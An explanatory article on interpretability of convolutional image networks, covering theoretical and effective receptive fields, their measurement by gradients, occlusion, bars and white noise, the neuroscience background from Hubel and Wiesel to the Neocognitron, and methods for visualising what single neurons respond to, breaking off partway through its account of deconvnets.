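# Where a deep network keeps its simple and complex features, and what pictures of neuron receptive fields show about it

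## What does it mean to ask where a network's features are?

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", by passing numbers through a stack of layers. A training procedure adjusts numbers stored in the network, often many millions of them, until its outputs match a large collection of labelled examples. Because no programmer wrote the rules for telling dogs from cats, researchers have to study the trained network to find out which properties of the input its parts respond to. They call these properties features; examples are a vertical edge and a dog's head.

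The standard answer for image networks is that neurons in lower layers learn edges and textures, while neurons in later layers learn parts and objects, such as faces. *SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) describes this as "commonly thought". *Spin glass theory and its new challenge* (2023) gives the answer in terms of size, with small elements like edges in earlier layers and larger properties in later ones. The two claims differ slightly, because a large feature can also be simple. The average brightness of a photograph, for example, depends on every pixel but is a very simple feature. Much of the difficulty in testing the standard answer comes from people using words like "where", "hierarchical" and "receptive field" in several senses at once.

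### A small image classifier

A network that classifies handwritten digits might take as input a greyscale image of 16 by 16 pixels, represented as 256 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It outputs ten scores, one for each digit, and its answer is the digit with the highest score.

The basic element is the neuron. A neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. The usual choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum alone and replaces a negative one with zero. For a neuron that takes in a patch of nine pixels, the output, or activation, is

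a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉ + b).

Suppose the weights are −1 in the left column of the patch, 0 in the middle and +1 in the right column, and the bias is zero. If the left of the patch is black and the right is white, the activation is 3. With the colours swapped, the sum is −3, which ReLU turns into 0. An evenly lit patch also gives 0, however bright it is. So this neuron responds to a vertical edge, dark on the left and light on the right, at one spot in the image.

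Such an edge can appear anywhere in a digit, so a convolution applies the same nine weights, called a filter, at every position. The 256 neurons that share the filter, one for each position, form a channel. If the classifier's first layer has eight filters, it has 2,048 neurons but only 72 weights, not counting biases. *Deep Learning to See* (2022) explains that this sharing forces the network to extract the same feature across the whole image.

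Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, note that some researchers call the whole filter and its map of outputs a "neuron", while others use the word only for a single position in the map. Hohman and colleagues treat "neuron" and "channel" as synonyms. The narrower usage, in which a neuron is one unit at one position, is safer because it separates what a filter responds to from where it responds.

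Pooling follows the convolution and shrinks each channel. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each two-by-two block. The window moves two positions at a time, a step length called the stride, so a 16-by-16 channel becomes 8 by 8. The network keeps the information that a block contained an edge but loses the edge's exact position.

The second layer has 16 filters, each covering three by three positions in all eight pooled channels. A neuron in this layer can combine a horizontal edge with a vertical edge beside it, and so respond to a corner. Its filter is only three positions wide, but the neuron depends on a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. A second pooling step leaves 16 channels of 4 by 4, or 256 numbers. Ten final neurons compute the scores, each with a weight for every number.

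A gradient measures how much one number changes when another changes slightly. Training computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Researchers can also hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of a single neuron's activation with respect to each pixel. When the edge neuron is active, the gradients for the nine pixels in its patch are its nine weights. Brightening a pixel on the right raises the activation, brightening one on the left lowers it, and pixels outside the patch have no effect. When the neuron's sum is below zero, ReLU makes every gradient zero, so the gradients don't show what the neuron responds to.

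### Four meanings of "where"

The feature "closed loop" would help this classifier recognise a 6 or a 9. We could say that the feature is in the second layer, meaning that the layer's activations, taken together, carry enough information to tell loops from other shapes. We could also make the stronger claim that it is in a particular neuron, or a channel of neurons, that is active for loops and little else.

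It may be that no such channel exists. Imagine that one channel responds to loops and crossings, and another to loops and line ends. Neither singles out loops, but the sum of the two is highest when a loop is present. The activations of all 16 channels at one position are a list of 16 numbers, or a point in a space of 16 dimensions, and a weighted sum of this kind picks out a direction in that space. Hohman and colleagues mention a method, TCAV, that works with whole layers in this way. It treats a layer's activations as a vector and uses the vectors in a yes-or-no classification task, to judge for instance how much stripes matter to the label "zebra". He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, likewise warn that features do not match single units perfectly when one unit responds to several things. (Sparse autoencoders, which are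 second networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned items, are a tool for finding such directions.)

Finally, "where" can mean a position in the image. A loop in the upper half suggests a 9, while a loop in the lower half suggests a 6. The classifier can tell the two digits apart by which neurons within a channel are active.

The claim about neurons is the strongest of these. If one neuron responds only to loops, then the layer has a direction for loops (full weight on that neuron and none on the rest) and carries information about loops. But a layer can do both without having any neuron that responds only to loops. Pictures of single neurons therefore test the strongest form of the standard answer, and if it fails that test, the weaker claim about layers could still be true.

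The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of analysis, a distinction that He and colleagues recommend: what a system computes, what representations and steps it uses, and which physical parts carry them out. The order of features from simple to complex belongs to the middle level, and the question of which neurons hold those features belongs to the lowest.

### Three meanings of "hierarchical"

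*Deep Nets* (2018) describes receptive fields in deeper layers as larger, more sensitive to specific patterns and less tied to exact locations. *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (2025) describes the conventional view of the brain in similar terms, as one of "progressively larger and more complex features". Summaries like these do not distinguish between scale, abstraction and composition.

Scale is how much of the input a feature covers. In the digit classifier, it grows from 3 by 3 pixels to 8 by 8 to the whole image. The wiring alone allows this growth, so an untrained network with random weights has it too.

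An abstraction captures what different things have in common. *A Dual-hierarchy Semantic Graph for Robust Object Recognition* (2019) gives the example of a chair, which is more abstract than an armchair but is not an abstraction of its legs and seat, because those are its parts. *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (2012) instead defines a high-level abstraction as a feature that only a deep sequence of transformations could compute efficiently. An edge detector needs a single layer, so it is very low-level. This definition is useful, but it makes abstract features deep by definition, so their depth can't then be presented as a discovery. It also limits only how early a feature can appear, so a late layer could still hold edges.

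Composition means that the network computes a complex feature from simpler ones, as in the corner neuron above. Hohman and colleagues say it is reasonable to hypothesise that networks do this, because pictures of features grow more complicated towards the output. The hypothesis is fair, but the pictures alone are not evidence of how one layer uses another.

Which features count as simple also depends on the network. In *Deep learning systems as complex networks* (2018), neurons in the first hidden layer learned to respond to blobs and small strokes, while edge detectors and digit shapes were among the more complex features of the deepest layers.

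Neuroscientists have had a similar confusion over the word "hierarchy". Hilgetag and Goulas (2020), in *'Hierarchy' in the organization of brain networks*, distinguish at least four uses of it. A famous wiring diagram of the primate visual cortex orders areas by the cortical layers in which their connections begin and end. Many viewers think the diagram shows distance from the eye and expect responses to grow more complex from level to level, but recordings have not confirmed this. Ordering the areas by the number of connection steps from the retina matches the timing of responses better and, apparently, their complexity too. The layer number in a plain artificial network is also a count of connection steps, which mildly supports the standard answer, though only by analogy.

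### Receptive fields, from the cat to the Neocognitron

The term "receptive field" is older than any of these networks. According to *A computational theory of visual receptive fields*, Sherrington introduced it for the area of the body surface where a stimulus could cause a reflex, and Hartline extended it to the area of the retina that must receive light for a given cell to fire.

Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, applied the idea to the visual cortex. They shone small spots of light into the eyes of anaesthetised cats while recording from single cells, and mapped where the light raised or suppressed each cell's firing rate. One cell had a narrow vertical strip of excitation with inhibitory areas on both sides. It responded strongly to a vertical slit of light over the strip, but not to a horizontal slit through the same centre,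 which covered a little of the strip and more of the flanks, so that excitation and inhibition cancelled. The edge neuron in the digit classifier combines its inputs in a similar way, with positive weights acting as excitation and negative weights as inhibition.

Three years later, Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, defined the receptive field as the region over which one can influence a cell's firing. A map of excitation and inhibition in that region is also a template of the stimulus that works best, and many later writers use the term to mean the template. Schwartz (2019), in *Computational Neuroscience*, gives students both a classical definition, the region, and a modern one, the filter that captures whatever in the stimulus generates responses. *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot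 timescale generalization* (2026) applies the second sense to text, looking for the letter, word or sentence that drives a unit most. *Invariance of visual operations at the level of receptive fields* uses the term for both. It is clearer to call the region the receptive field and the template the preferred pattern.

Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 recordings show that finding the region a cell responds to may not reveal the pattern it prefers. They classed 233 of their 303 cells as simple, with fields that divided into excitatory and inhibitory parts, and the other 70 as complex. (They studied 117 of the simple cells mainly with moving stimuli and allowed that some of these might have proved complex.) One complex cell ignored round spots of any size but responded to a horizontal slit almost anywhere in a field three degrees across. Its region was easy to find, but mapping the region with spots revealed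 nothing about the pattern. For such cells, Hubel and Wiesel had to try one shape after another, and they warned that this could lead them to over- or underestimate the complexity of the best stimulus. Anyone who searches for the preferred pattern of an artificial neuron runs the same risk.

Hubel and Wiesel explained complex cells by suggesting that each receives input from many simple cells with the same orientation and slightly shifted positions, so that an edge anywhere in the area excites at least one of them. This is the original form of the idea that complex features are composed from simpler ones. They inferred the scheme, which they called tentative, from the resemblance between the two kinds of receptive field and from the clustering of cells with the same orientation in columns. A complex cell is less selective than its presumed inputs, because it responds to an orientation more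 or less regardless of place, so features don't simply become more specific at each stage.

In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) turned the scheme into a simulated network for recognising patterns. The network took a 16 by 16 input and had alternating layers of S-cells and C-cells, modelled on simple and complex cells. Each S-cell learned to respond to a feature at one place, and all the S-cells in a "cell-plane" shared the same weights, as the neurons in a channel do. A C-cell responded strongly whenever at least one of a small group of S-cells did, which is very nearly max pooling. After Fukushima had presented the digits 0 to 4 twenty times each, without labels, each digit activated just one cell in the last layer, wherever the digit appeared in the image. The network also worked with ten digits, but only with careful tuning.

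Fukushima wrote that cells at higher stages tend to respond to more complicated features, have larger receptive fields and tolerate shifts in position. This is most of the standard answer now given for deep networks, which were built decades later. But he conceded that the biological hierarchy does not hold in its original form, since some complex cells receive direct connections that bypass simple cells. He also built the larger fields and the tolerance for shifts into the Neocognitron, so the network learned only the features. Its success shows that a hierarchy of this kind can recognise digits, but not that a network left to learn freely will develop one.

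### What evidence would settle it

The wiring limits how large a region of the input can affect a neuron, but researchers have to measure how much of that region actually matters. Finding late neurons that depend on only small patches would be evidence against the standard answer.

To show that features grow more complex with depth, researchers need the preferred patterns of many neurons at every depth, and they must choose the neurons without regard to how good the pictures look. A few clear dog heads from a late layer do not show that the layer mostly holds objects. Object neurons in the first layers would be strong evidence against the claim, as would a late layer full of edges and textures, or an order that changed from one training run to the next.

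Testing whether a network builds complex features from simpler ones requires intervening on it. If a face neuron builds on neurons for eyes and edges, its weights should trace back to those neurons, and switching them off should weaken its response to faces. If the response didn't change, that would suggest that the network computes the feature in some other way, or has a second route to it.

All of these tests depend on each neuron having one preferred pattern. If a neuron responds as strongly to the loop of a 6 as to the bar of a 7, a picture of either one alone misdescribes it. The standard answer would then be wrong about neurons, though it might still hold for directions or whole layers.

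## How much of the input can affect a neuron?

The standard answer, in its simplest version, is that a late neuron should depend on more of the image than an early one. The wiring guarantees part of this. Each neuron in a convolutional network takes its inputs from a small window in the layer below, the neurons in that window have windows of their own, and so on down to the pixels. The region of pixels reached this way is the neuron's theoretical receptive field. It contains every pixel that could affect the neuron, including many whose effect is tiny.

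### Calculating the theoretical receptive field

A square filter works the same way horizontally and vertically, so it is enough to do the calculation for a single row of pixels. Suppose a layer has filters of width k and stride s, and we want to know how many input positions feed into r neighbouring output positions. The first window covers k input positions. Each of the remaining r − 1 windows starts s positions further along, which extends the region by s. The total is k + s(r − 1). Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, write this as a recurrence:

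r(l−1) = s(l) · r(l) + k(l) − s(l)

Here r(l) is the number of positions in layer l that can affect the chosen neuron. The calculation starts at the neuron, where r = 1, and works down to the image, layer 0.

In the digit classifier from the previous section, a neuron in the second convolutional layer covers 3 positions of a pooled channel. The pooling step has width 2 and stride 2, so those 3 positions depend on 2·3 + 2 − 2 = 6 positions in the first layer. The first layer has width 3 and stride 1, so the 6 positions depend on 6 + 3 − 1 = 8 pixels.

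Subtracting 1 from both sides turns the recurrence into r(l−1) − 1 = s(l) · (r(l) − 1) + (k(l) − 1). If we apply this layer after layer, we get a formula for the width of the field in the image:

r(0) = 1 + Σ (k(l) − 1) · s(1) · s(2) · … · s(l−1)

The sum covers every layer from the first to the neuron's own. Each layer adds k − 1 steps, and each step's length in pixels is the product of the strides of all earlier layers. If every stride is 1, a layer with filters three positions wide adds two pixels. A single stride of 2 doubles what every later layer adds. ReLU acts on one position at a time, so it adds nothing. Padding, a border of zeros that designers often put around a layer's input, moves the field without changing its width, though part of the field may lie outside the image.

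The strides add up quickly in AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet photo-recognition competition. It has five convolutional layers, three of which are followed by max pooling, and then three fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes input from the whole layer below.

| Layer | Filter width | Stride | Length of a step (pixels) | Pixels added | Theoretical field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
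| conv1 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| pool1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| conv2 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 32 | 51 |
| pool2 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 67 |
| conv3 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 99 |
| conv4 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 131 |
| conv5 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 163 |
| pool5 | 3 | 2 | 16 | 32 | 195 |

The small filters of conv5 add three times as many pixels to the receptive field as the large filters of conv1, because neighboring inputs to conv5 are 16 pixels apart in the image, while those to conv1 are 1 pixel apart. *Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2* reports reducing the stride of conv1 from 4 to 2 to bring the network closer to the ratio of receptive field sizes in the first two areas of the visual cortex. This shrank the receptive field after the second pooling step from 67 pixels to 39, which matches the formula.

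Araujo and colleagues derive the position of each field as well as its size, so researchers can find the patch of the image that a given neuron covers. The centres of neighbouring fields in pool5 are 32 pixels apart and each field is 195 pixels wide, so neighbouring neurons share most of their input.

The terminology in this area is inconsistent. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (Le and Borji, 2017) uses "receptive field" for the window in the layer directly below a neuron, and "effective receptive field" for the region of the image calculated above. It adds that computer vision researchers sometimes confuse the two. Most later papers use "effective receptive field" to mean a measurement of how much each pixel affects the neuron.

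### Fields larger than the image

Later networks have much larger theoretical receptive fields. For the last convolutional layers, Araujo and colleagues give 212 pixels for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50, 2,071 for Inception-v4 and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2. Such networks commonly take images 224 pixels wide, and some take slightly larger ones.

A neuron at the centre of a layer can depend on every pixel once its field is as wide as the image. A neuron in the corner needs a field about twice as wide, because half of that width lies outside the image. The fields in ResNet-50's last convolutional layer are wide enough even for corner neurons, so every neuron in that layer could in principle depend on every pixel. The rest of each field covers padding, which carries no information about the image. For such layers, the theoretical field no longer helps show which part of the image a neuron uses.

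Nor does a deeper network always have a larger field. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, calculated 899 pixels for ResNet-34 but only 427 for ResNet-50, because the two networks place their strides differently. (The difference between 427 and the earlier figure of 483 comes from different implementations of ResNet-50.)

Some networks also have more than one route from the image to a neuron. Inception networks have parallel branches with different filters, and ResNets have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past one or more convolutions and add it to their output. The figures above are for the route with the largest receptive field, and other routes can cover much less of the image.

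Richter, Schöning and colleagues (2021), in *Should You Go Deeper?*, studied what layers do once their receptive field is larger than the image. They trained four VGG networks of different depths on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on each layer's activations to measure how well those activations alone could identify the object. Probe accuracy rose from layer to layer until the input to a layer already had a receptive field wider than 32 pixels, then stopped rising. The result was the same on a second dataset whose images were shrunk to the same size. *Size Matters* (2021) calls the layers before this point the "solving" stage and those after it the "compressing" stage.

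In networks with two parallel routes, Richter and colleagues found that the border depended on the route with the smallest receptive field, while the route with the largest had no apparent effect. The networks therefore did not use distant pixels as soon as their wiring allowed. Skip connections let layers past the border improve the result. The probes measure how useful a layer is for the task, not how complex its features are, but they suggest that in a plain network with small images, the later layers have no larger context left to use.

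Araujo and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet rose roughly with the logarithm of receptive field size, and conjectured that a large field is necessary for recognition but not sufficient. Kim and colleagues object that ResNet-152 and a wider version of ResNet-50 are almost equally accurate, at 78.3 and 78.5 percent, although their fields are 1,451 and 427 pixels. This is a good reason not to score networks by field size, but it doesn't refute the claim that a large field is necessary, since both fields are much larger than the image.

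### Why the centre of the field counts most

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, define the effective receptive field as the region of pixels that have a non-negligible impact on a neuron. They measure impact as ∂y/∂x(i,j), the gradient of the neuron's output y with respect to the pixel at (i,j). To compute it, they set the gradient to 1 at the chosen neuron and to 0 at every other neuron in its layer, then backpropagate it to the input. Because the result depends on the image, they average it over many inputs.

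Suppose the input is a single row of pixels and the network has two layers of filters three positions wide, with every weight equal to 1 and no ReLU. The top neuron's theoretical field is five pixels wide, and the numbers of routes from those pixels to the neuron are 1, 2, 3, 2, 1. With a third layer, the counts become 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1. Each route contributes the product of the weights along it, here 1, so a pixel's count is also the gradient of the neuron's output with respect to that pixel. In two dimensions, we multiply the count for the row by the count for the column, so after two layers the centre pixel has nine times the influence of a corner pixel.

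If the filters are two positions wide, the counts are the binomial coefficients. Four layers give 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, which are also the numbers of ways to get zero to four heads from four coin tosses. As the number of layers grows, these counts approach the bell-shaped curve of a Gaussian distribution.

The comparison with coin tosses works for wider filters too. Suppose the weights of a filter are positive and add up to 1. We can then treat them as probabilities and follow a random route from the neuron down to the pixels, choosing one position in the window at each layer. The pixel where the route ends depends on the sum of n independent steps, one for each layer. By the central limit theorem, such a sum is approximately Gaussian when n is large, and its variance is n times the variance of one step. For a filter with k equal weights, the variance of a step is (k² − 1)/12, so the standard deviation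 of the effective receptive field is

σ = √(n(k² − 1)/12).

With 20 layers of filters three positions wide, the theoretical receptive field is 1 + 20·2 = 41 pixels wide, but the gradient's spread, σ, is only √(20·8/12), or about 3.7 pixels. Along one row, about 377 million routes connect the neuron to the middle pixel, and only one connects it to each end pixel. In two dimensions, the central 15 by 15 pixels cover 13 percent of the field's area but account for over 90 percent of the total gradient.

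The formula also shows that the effective field grows with the square root of depth, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to depth. Going from 20 layers to 80 widens the theoretical field from 41 pixels to 161 but only doubles σ, to about 7.3. The deeper neuron therefore uses more pixels, but a smaller fraction of its theoretical field.

Real networks have negative weights and ReLU. Luo and colleagues extend the argument to random weights with a mean of zero. Positive and negative contributions then cancel on average, but the variance of the gradient is distributed across the field in the same way as the route counts. For ReLU, they have to assume that whether a neuron is active is independent of the weights, which is not strictly true. In simulations with random weights, the effective field grew as depth to the power 0.56, and its share of the theoretical field fell as depth to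 the power −0.43. These are close to the predicted powers of 0.5 and −0.5, so the approximation is reasonable for an untrained network. They also found that strides larger than 1 widen the effective field considerably, while skip connections make it smaller.

### What training changes

Training makes weights depend on one another and on the data, so we can't use the theory to work out how large a trained network's effective fields are. Luo and colleagues measured them in two ResNets. The first classified CIFAR-10 images and had a theoretical field of 74 pixels, more than twice the width of the image. Its effective field grew considerably during training but still did not fill the image. The second network labelled every part of a street scene as road, car and so on, and had a theoretical field of 505 pixels. Its effective field grew from about 100 to about 150 pixels across during training,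 but still covered less than a tenth of the theoretical field's area.

These results show that the size of the effective field depends on both wiring and training. A network with random weights already had an effective field 100 pixels across, so a large field alone does not show that the network has learned anything. Training must have caused the growth from 100 to 150 pixels, because the wiring stayed the same.

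Kim and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the effective field of each of nine ResNets and closely related networks, all trained on ImageNet. Their results don't follow the square-root law. The theoretical field grew from 427 pixels in ResNet-50 to 971 in ResNet-101 and 1,451 in ResNet-152, but the standard deviation of the effective field was about 64 pixels in ResNet-50 and about 60 in the other two. Skip connections may be part of the reason, since they create many short routes through the network. Image size may also matter, because a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 60 pixels already spans most of a 224-pixel image. It isn't a hard limit, though, since ResNet-34 reached about 96.

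Kim and colleagues averaged over all the channels at the central position of the layer, so their figures describe a typical neuron and could hide large differences between neurons.

The effective field's size changes more regularly across the layers of one network. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) reports effective fields in ResNet-50, averaged over 5,000 photographs. A ResNet has several stages, with a stride of 2 between each stage and the next. From stage to stage, the effective field grew by nearly the same ratio as the stride. So the effective field gets larger towards the output of a trained network, and the strides seem to explain most of the increase.

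The fit to a Gaussian is only approximate. Inside the bell shape, Kim and colleagues found a checkerboard in which some pixels had much more influence than their immediate neighbors. The cause is a filter of odd width moving with a stride of 2. Along a row, a filter three positions wide covers every second pixel twice and the others once, and the imbalance builds up over several layers. Le and Borji had already noticed the uneven coverage when they calculated each neuron's projective field, the set of neurons in the next layer that receive its output. They found that the field's size varies with position when the stride doesn't divide the filter width, but they could not say whether this caused practical problems. When Kim and colleagues switched to filters of even width, the checkerboard disappeared, but accuracy on a standard classification task fell slightly.

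The gap between the input that can reach a neuron and the input that affects it also appears outside image networks. *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) studies neural processes, models that predict a function's value at a new point from scattered observations. It measures how much of a prediction's sensitivity comes from observations near that point, and finds that the convolutional models depend mainly on these nearby observations. It also warns that when a theoretical receptive field covers the whole input, the effective one need not. This also applies to attention, which can reach the whole input in a single layer.

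### Covering up parts of real images

A gradient measures the effect of a very small change to a pixel. It may miss the effect of removing a whole patch, which is closer to what we mean when we ask which part of a photograph a neuron responds to. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) tested this by covering parts of images. They used two networks with the same AlexNet-type architecture. One was trained to classify objects using 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, and the other to classify scenes, such as bedrooms and streets, using 2.4 million photographs from a collection called Places.

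For each neuron, they first searched about 200,000 images for those that activated it most strongly. They then covered an 11-by-11-pixel square in one of these images with random values, ran the image through the network and recorded how much the activation changed. Moving the square three pixels at a time gave about 5,000 covered copies of each image, which they used to map where covering made a large difference. Finally, they shifted the maps to put the neuron's position at the centre and averaged them over the top images to get the measured receptive field.

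| Layer | Theoretical width (pixels) | Measured, scene network | Measured, object network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

In pool1 the measured field is nearly as wide as the theoretical one. By pool5, the last of these layers, it is only 37 percent as wide in the scene network, so it covers about a seventh of the area. From the first row to the last, the theoretical width grows tenfold and the measured width fourfold.

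The average width increased at every step in both networks, which supports the claim about scale. But the widths in different layers overlap. Zhou and colleagues give a spread of 20 pixels either side of the average for pool5 in the scene network. A neuron at the lower end of that range has a field 52 pixels wide, the same as an average neuron in conv3. Many late neurons therefore depend on fairly small patches, even though their connections would let them use most of the image.

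The method uses only the images that activate a neuron most, so it could miss regions that matter to weaker responses. If an image contains two patches that would each be enough to activate the neuron, covering one may change little. Fu (2023) points out in *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks* that a neuron that responds to fine detail may react to the noise in a random square much as it did to the pixels underneath, and that noise can lower the activation of a neuron that prefers a blank area. A change in activation therefore does not always mean that the square hid something the neuron was responding to.

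*Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes* uses the same technique. It uses the position of the largest change in each map to locate the neuron's receptive field, and the size of that change to measure how selective the neuron is for what is there.

### Mapping with bars and noise

Physiologists still locate receptive fields with simple shapes, as Hubel and Wiesel did. In an artificial network, researchers can check the results by also mapping the same neuron with gradients or by covering up parts of images. Fu did this for AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18. He showed each neuron 33,984 black or white bars of different lengths, widths, orientations and positions, then summed the bars that produced strong responses, weighting each by its response. The sum maps the region where bars excite the neuron. He made a reference map by applying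 guided backpropagation to the 100 natural image patches that activated the neuron most. This variant of the gradient method discards negative signals as it works back through the layers. Maps made by covering up parts of the images agreed closely with this reference.

In AlexNet's second convolutional layer, the bars worked fairly well, with a correlation of 0.81 between the horizontal positions of the excitatory regions in the two kinds of map. The agreement fell sharply in deeper layers, and VGG16 showed the same pattern. In ResNet18, the agreement rose and fell from layer to layer, which Fu suspects has to do with the network's skip connections.

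Fu's explanation is that bars are poor stimuli for these neurons. In AlexNet, the best bar usually produced less than half the average response to the ten best natural patches, and no neuron responded more strongly to any bar than to its best natural patch. Colour was part of the problem for some neurons. One neuron in the third convolutional layer responded to a magenta spot near the centre of its field, but mapping with black and white bars placed its excitatory region on the wrong side. Coloured bars corrected this mistake but didn't stop the general decline with depth, so Fu suggests that many deep neurons need a combination of shape, colour and texture.

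For Hubel and Wiesel's complex cells, only the preferred pattern was hard to find. Fu's results show that the region of the input that affects a neuron can also be hard to find if the stimulus differs too much from its preferred pattern.

White noise seems to avoid the need to choose a stimulus. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) use a technique from physiology called spike-triggered averaging. The researcher shows a neuron many random images and averages them, weighting each by the neuron's response. Patterns shared by the images that excite the neuron remain in the average, and the rest cancels out. For the edge neuron in the digit classifier, the average would be proportional to its nine weights.

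This works because the edge neuron computes a single weighted sum. In general, the method estimates only a linear receptive field, and the estimate is unbiased only if the noise has no preferred direction, as with Gaussian white noise. A neuron that responds equally to an edge and to the same edge with its colours swapped would produce a blank average, because the two patterns cancel. A related technique, spike-triggered covariance, can find several patterns at once, but Borji and Lin leave it for later work.

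Noise also rarely contains the complex patterns that late neurons might prefer. Borji and Lin applied the same idea to the output of a small digit classifier, averaging the noise images that it assigned to each digit. With a million noise images, they obtained recognisable shapes for the digits 0 to 7. On ImageNet they used a million images with some structure, but a ResNet-152 assigned none of them to 564 of its 1,000 classes, which left nothing to average for those classes. The images were also much smaller than the network's training images, which probably contributed.

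### Why size does not settle what the feature is

Richter and colleagues note that the theoretical receptive field sets an upper limit on the size of a feature. A conv1 neuron in AlexNet covers 11 by 11 pixels, so it can't respond to the whole of a dog that fills the photograph. But the receptive field doesn't set a lower limit on complexity. A pool5 neuron could respond to a vertical edge anywhere in its field, and the size measurements would be as consistent with that as with a response to a dog's head.

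This is a practical problem in the two networks that Zhou and colleagues studied, whose measured fields differ by less than two pixels in every layer in the table. The researchers ran about 200,000 images, roughly half of objects and half of scenes, through both networks and picked out the 100 that activated each layer most on average. At pool2 the networks had similar preferences, with 55 object pictures in the top 100 for the object network and 47 for the scene network. The preferences already differed clearly at conv4, where the average measured fields were 60.4 and 60.0 pixels wide, and in the second fully connected layer the counts of object pictures were 78 and 24. Crowd workers who described what individual neurons responded to also found more objects in the scene network and more parts of objects in the object network.

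## How is the pattern a neuron responds to made visible?

The size of a neuron's receptive field doesn't show what pattern the neuron responds to, so researchers also need a picture of that pattern. They can display the neuron's weights, search a dataset for images that activate it, trace an activation back to the pixels of one image, or compute an image from scratch.

### Displaying the weights

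A first-layer filter has one weight for each pixel in its window (three for colour images), so researchers can display it as a small image. If black stands for the most negative weight and white for the most positive, the edge filter in the digit classifier appears as a black left column, a grey middle and a white right column.

This picture is also the neuron's preferred pattern. We can treat a patch as a list of numbers and call the square root of the sum of their squares its length. Among all patches of a given length, the one proportional to the filter gives the largest weighted sum. (Some pixel values must be negative for this to work, as they are once researchers have subtracted the average brightness.)

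Displaying weights can also reveal faults in a network. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus found that AlexNet's first-layer filters covered very coarse and very fine patterns but little in between. The first layer's stride of 4 also caused false patterns in pictures of the second layer, which were made with a method described below. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filter width from 11 to 7 and the stride from 4 to 2, and the network classified images more accurately.

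In deeper layers, the weights multiply activations instead of pixels, so they would be hard to interpret if displayed directly. One solution is to replace each first-layer neuron with its filter. For example, a second-layer neuron might have a weight of 2 on a vertical-edge neuron and 1 on a horizontal-edge neuron beside it. Adding twice the vertical-edge filter to the horizontal-edge filter, each at its own position, gives a picture of a corner.

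This calculation leaves out ReLU, so it is exact only when every neuron involved is active. If the second-layer neuron adds the outputs of a dark-to-light edge neuron and a light-to-dark edge neuron at the same position, their filters cancel and the picture is blank. Researchers also get a blank picture when they average the white-noise images that activate such a neuron.

In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) used a similar approach on a network with 12 convolutional layers and no max pooling. They sent a signal backwards from one neuron through the weights, without an input image, and dropped negative values along the way. This produced clear patterns for the first three layers but no sharp structure for higher ones. They explained the difference by proposing that a higher neuron tolerates more variation, so no single image represents everything that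 activates it.

### Collecting top-activating examples

A simpler approach is to run a large set of images through the network and keep those that activate the neuron most. Researchers usually crop each image to the neuron's theoretical receptive field. For a channel, they find the position with the highest activation and crop around it. This method requires only activations, not gradients or weights.

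The dataset images that activate a neuron most strongly are real, so they can't contain anything added by the visualisation method. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) adds that researchers can use a dataset to look at images that activate the neuron less, and so see its whole range of activation.

The main difficulty is working out what the examples have in common. The measured receptive fields in pool5 covered only about a seventh of the theoretical area, so most of each crop may be irrelevant. Zeiler and Fergus showed the top nine patches for each randomly selected channel. For one channel in the fifth layer, the patches seemed to have little in common, but another method suggested that the channel responded to the grass in the background.

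Correlations in the dataset can also make the top examples ambiguous. If nearly every photograph of a fish also contains water, the top examples can't show whether the fish or the water activates the neuron. The examples also can't show a pattern that the dataset doesn't contain.

### Tracing an activation back to the pixels

The method that picked out the grass is Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which runs the trained network's operations in reverse. It starts with a normal pass of a real image through the network. The researcher chooses one activation and sets all the others in its layer to zero, then carries the remaining signal down to the pixels by repeating these steps:

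1. **Unpool.** During the forward pass, the method stored the position of the activation that max pooling kept from each block, so it can now put the signal back there and fill the rest of the block with zeros.
2. **Rectify.** Negative values become zero, as in ReLU.
3. **Apply the transposed filters.** Each value is multiplied by the weights of its filter and added to the positions from which the neuron took its input. For an edge neuron with an activation of 3, this writes −3 into the left column of the patch, 0 into the middle and 3 into the right.

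The result looks like a small piece of the original image in which the structures that contributed most to the activation stand out.

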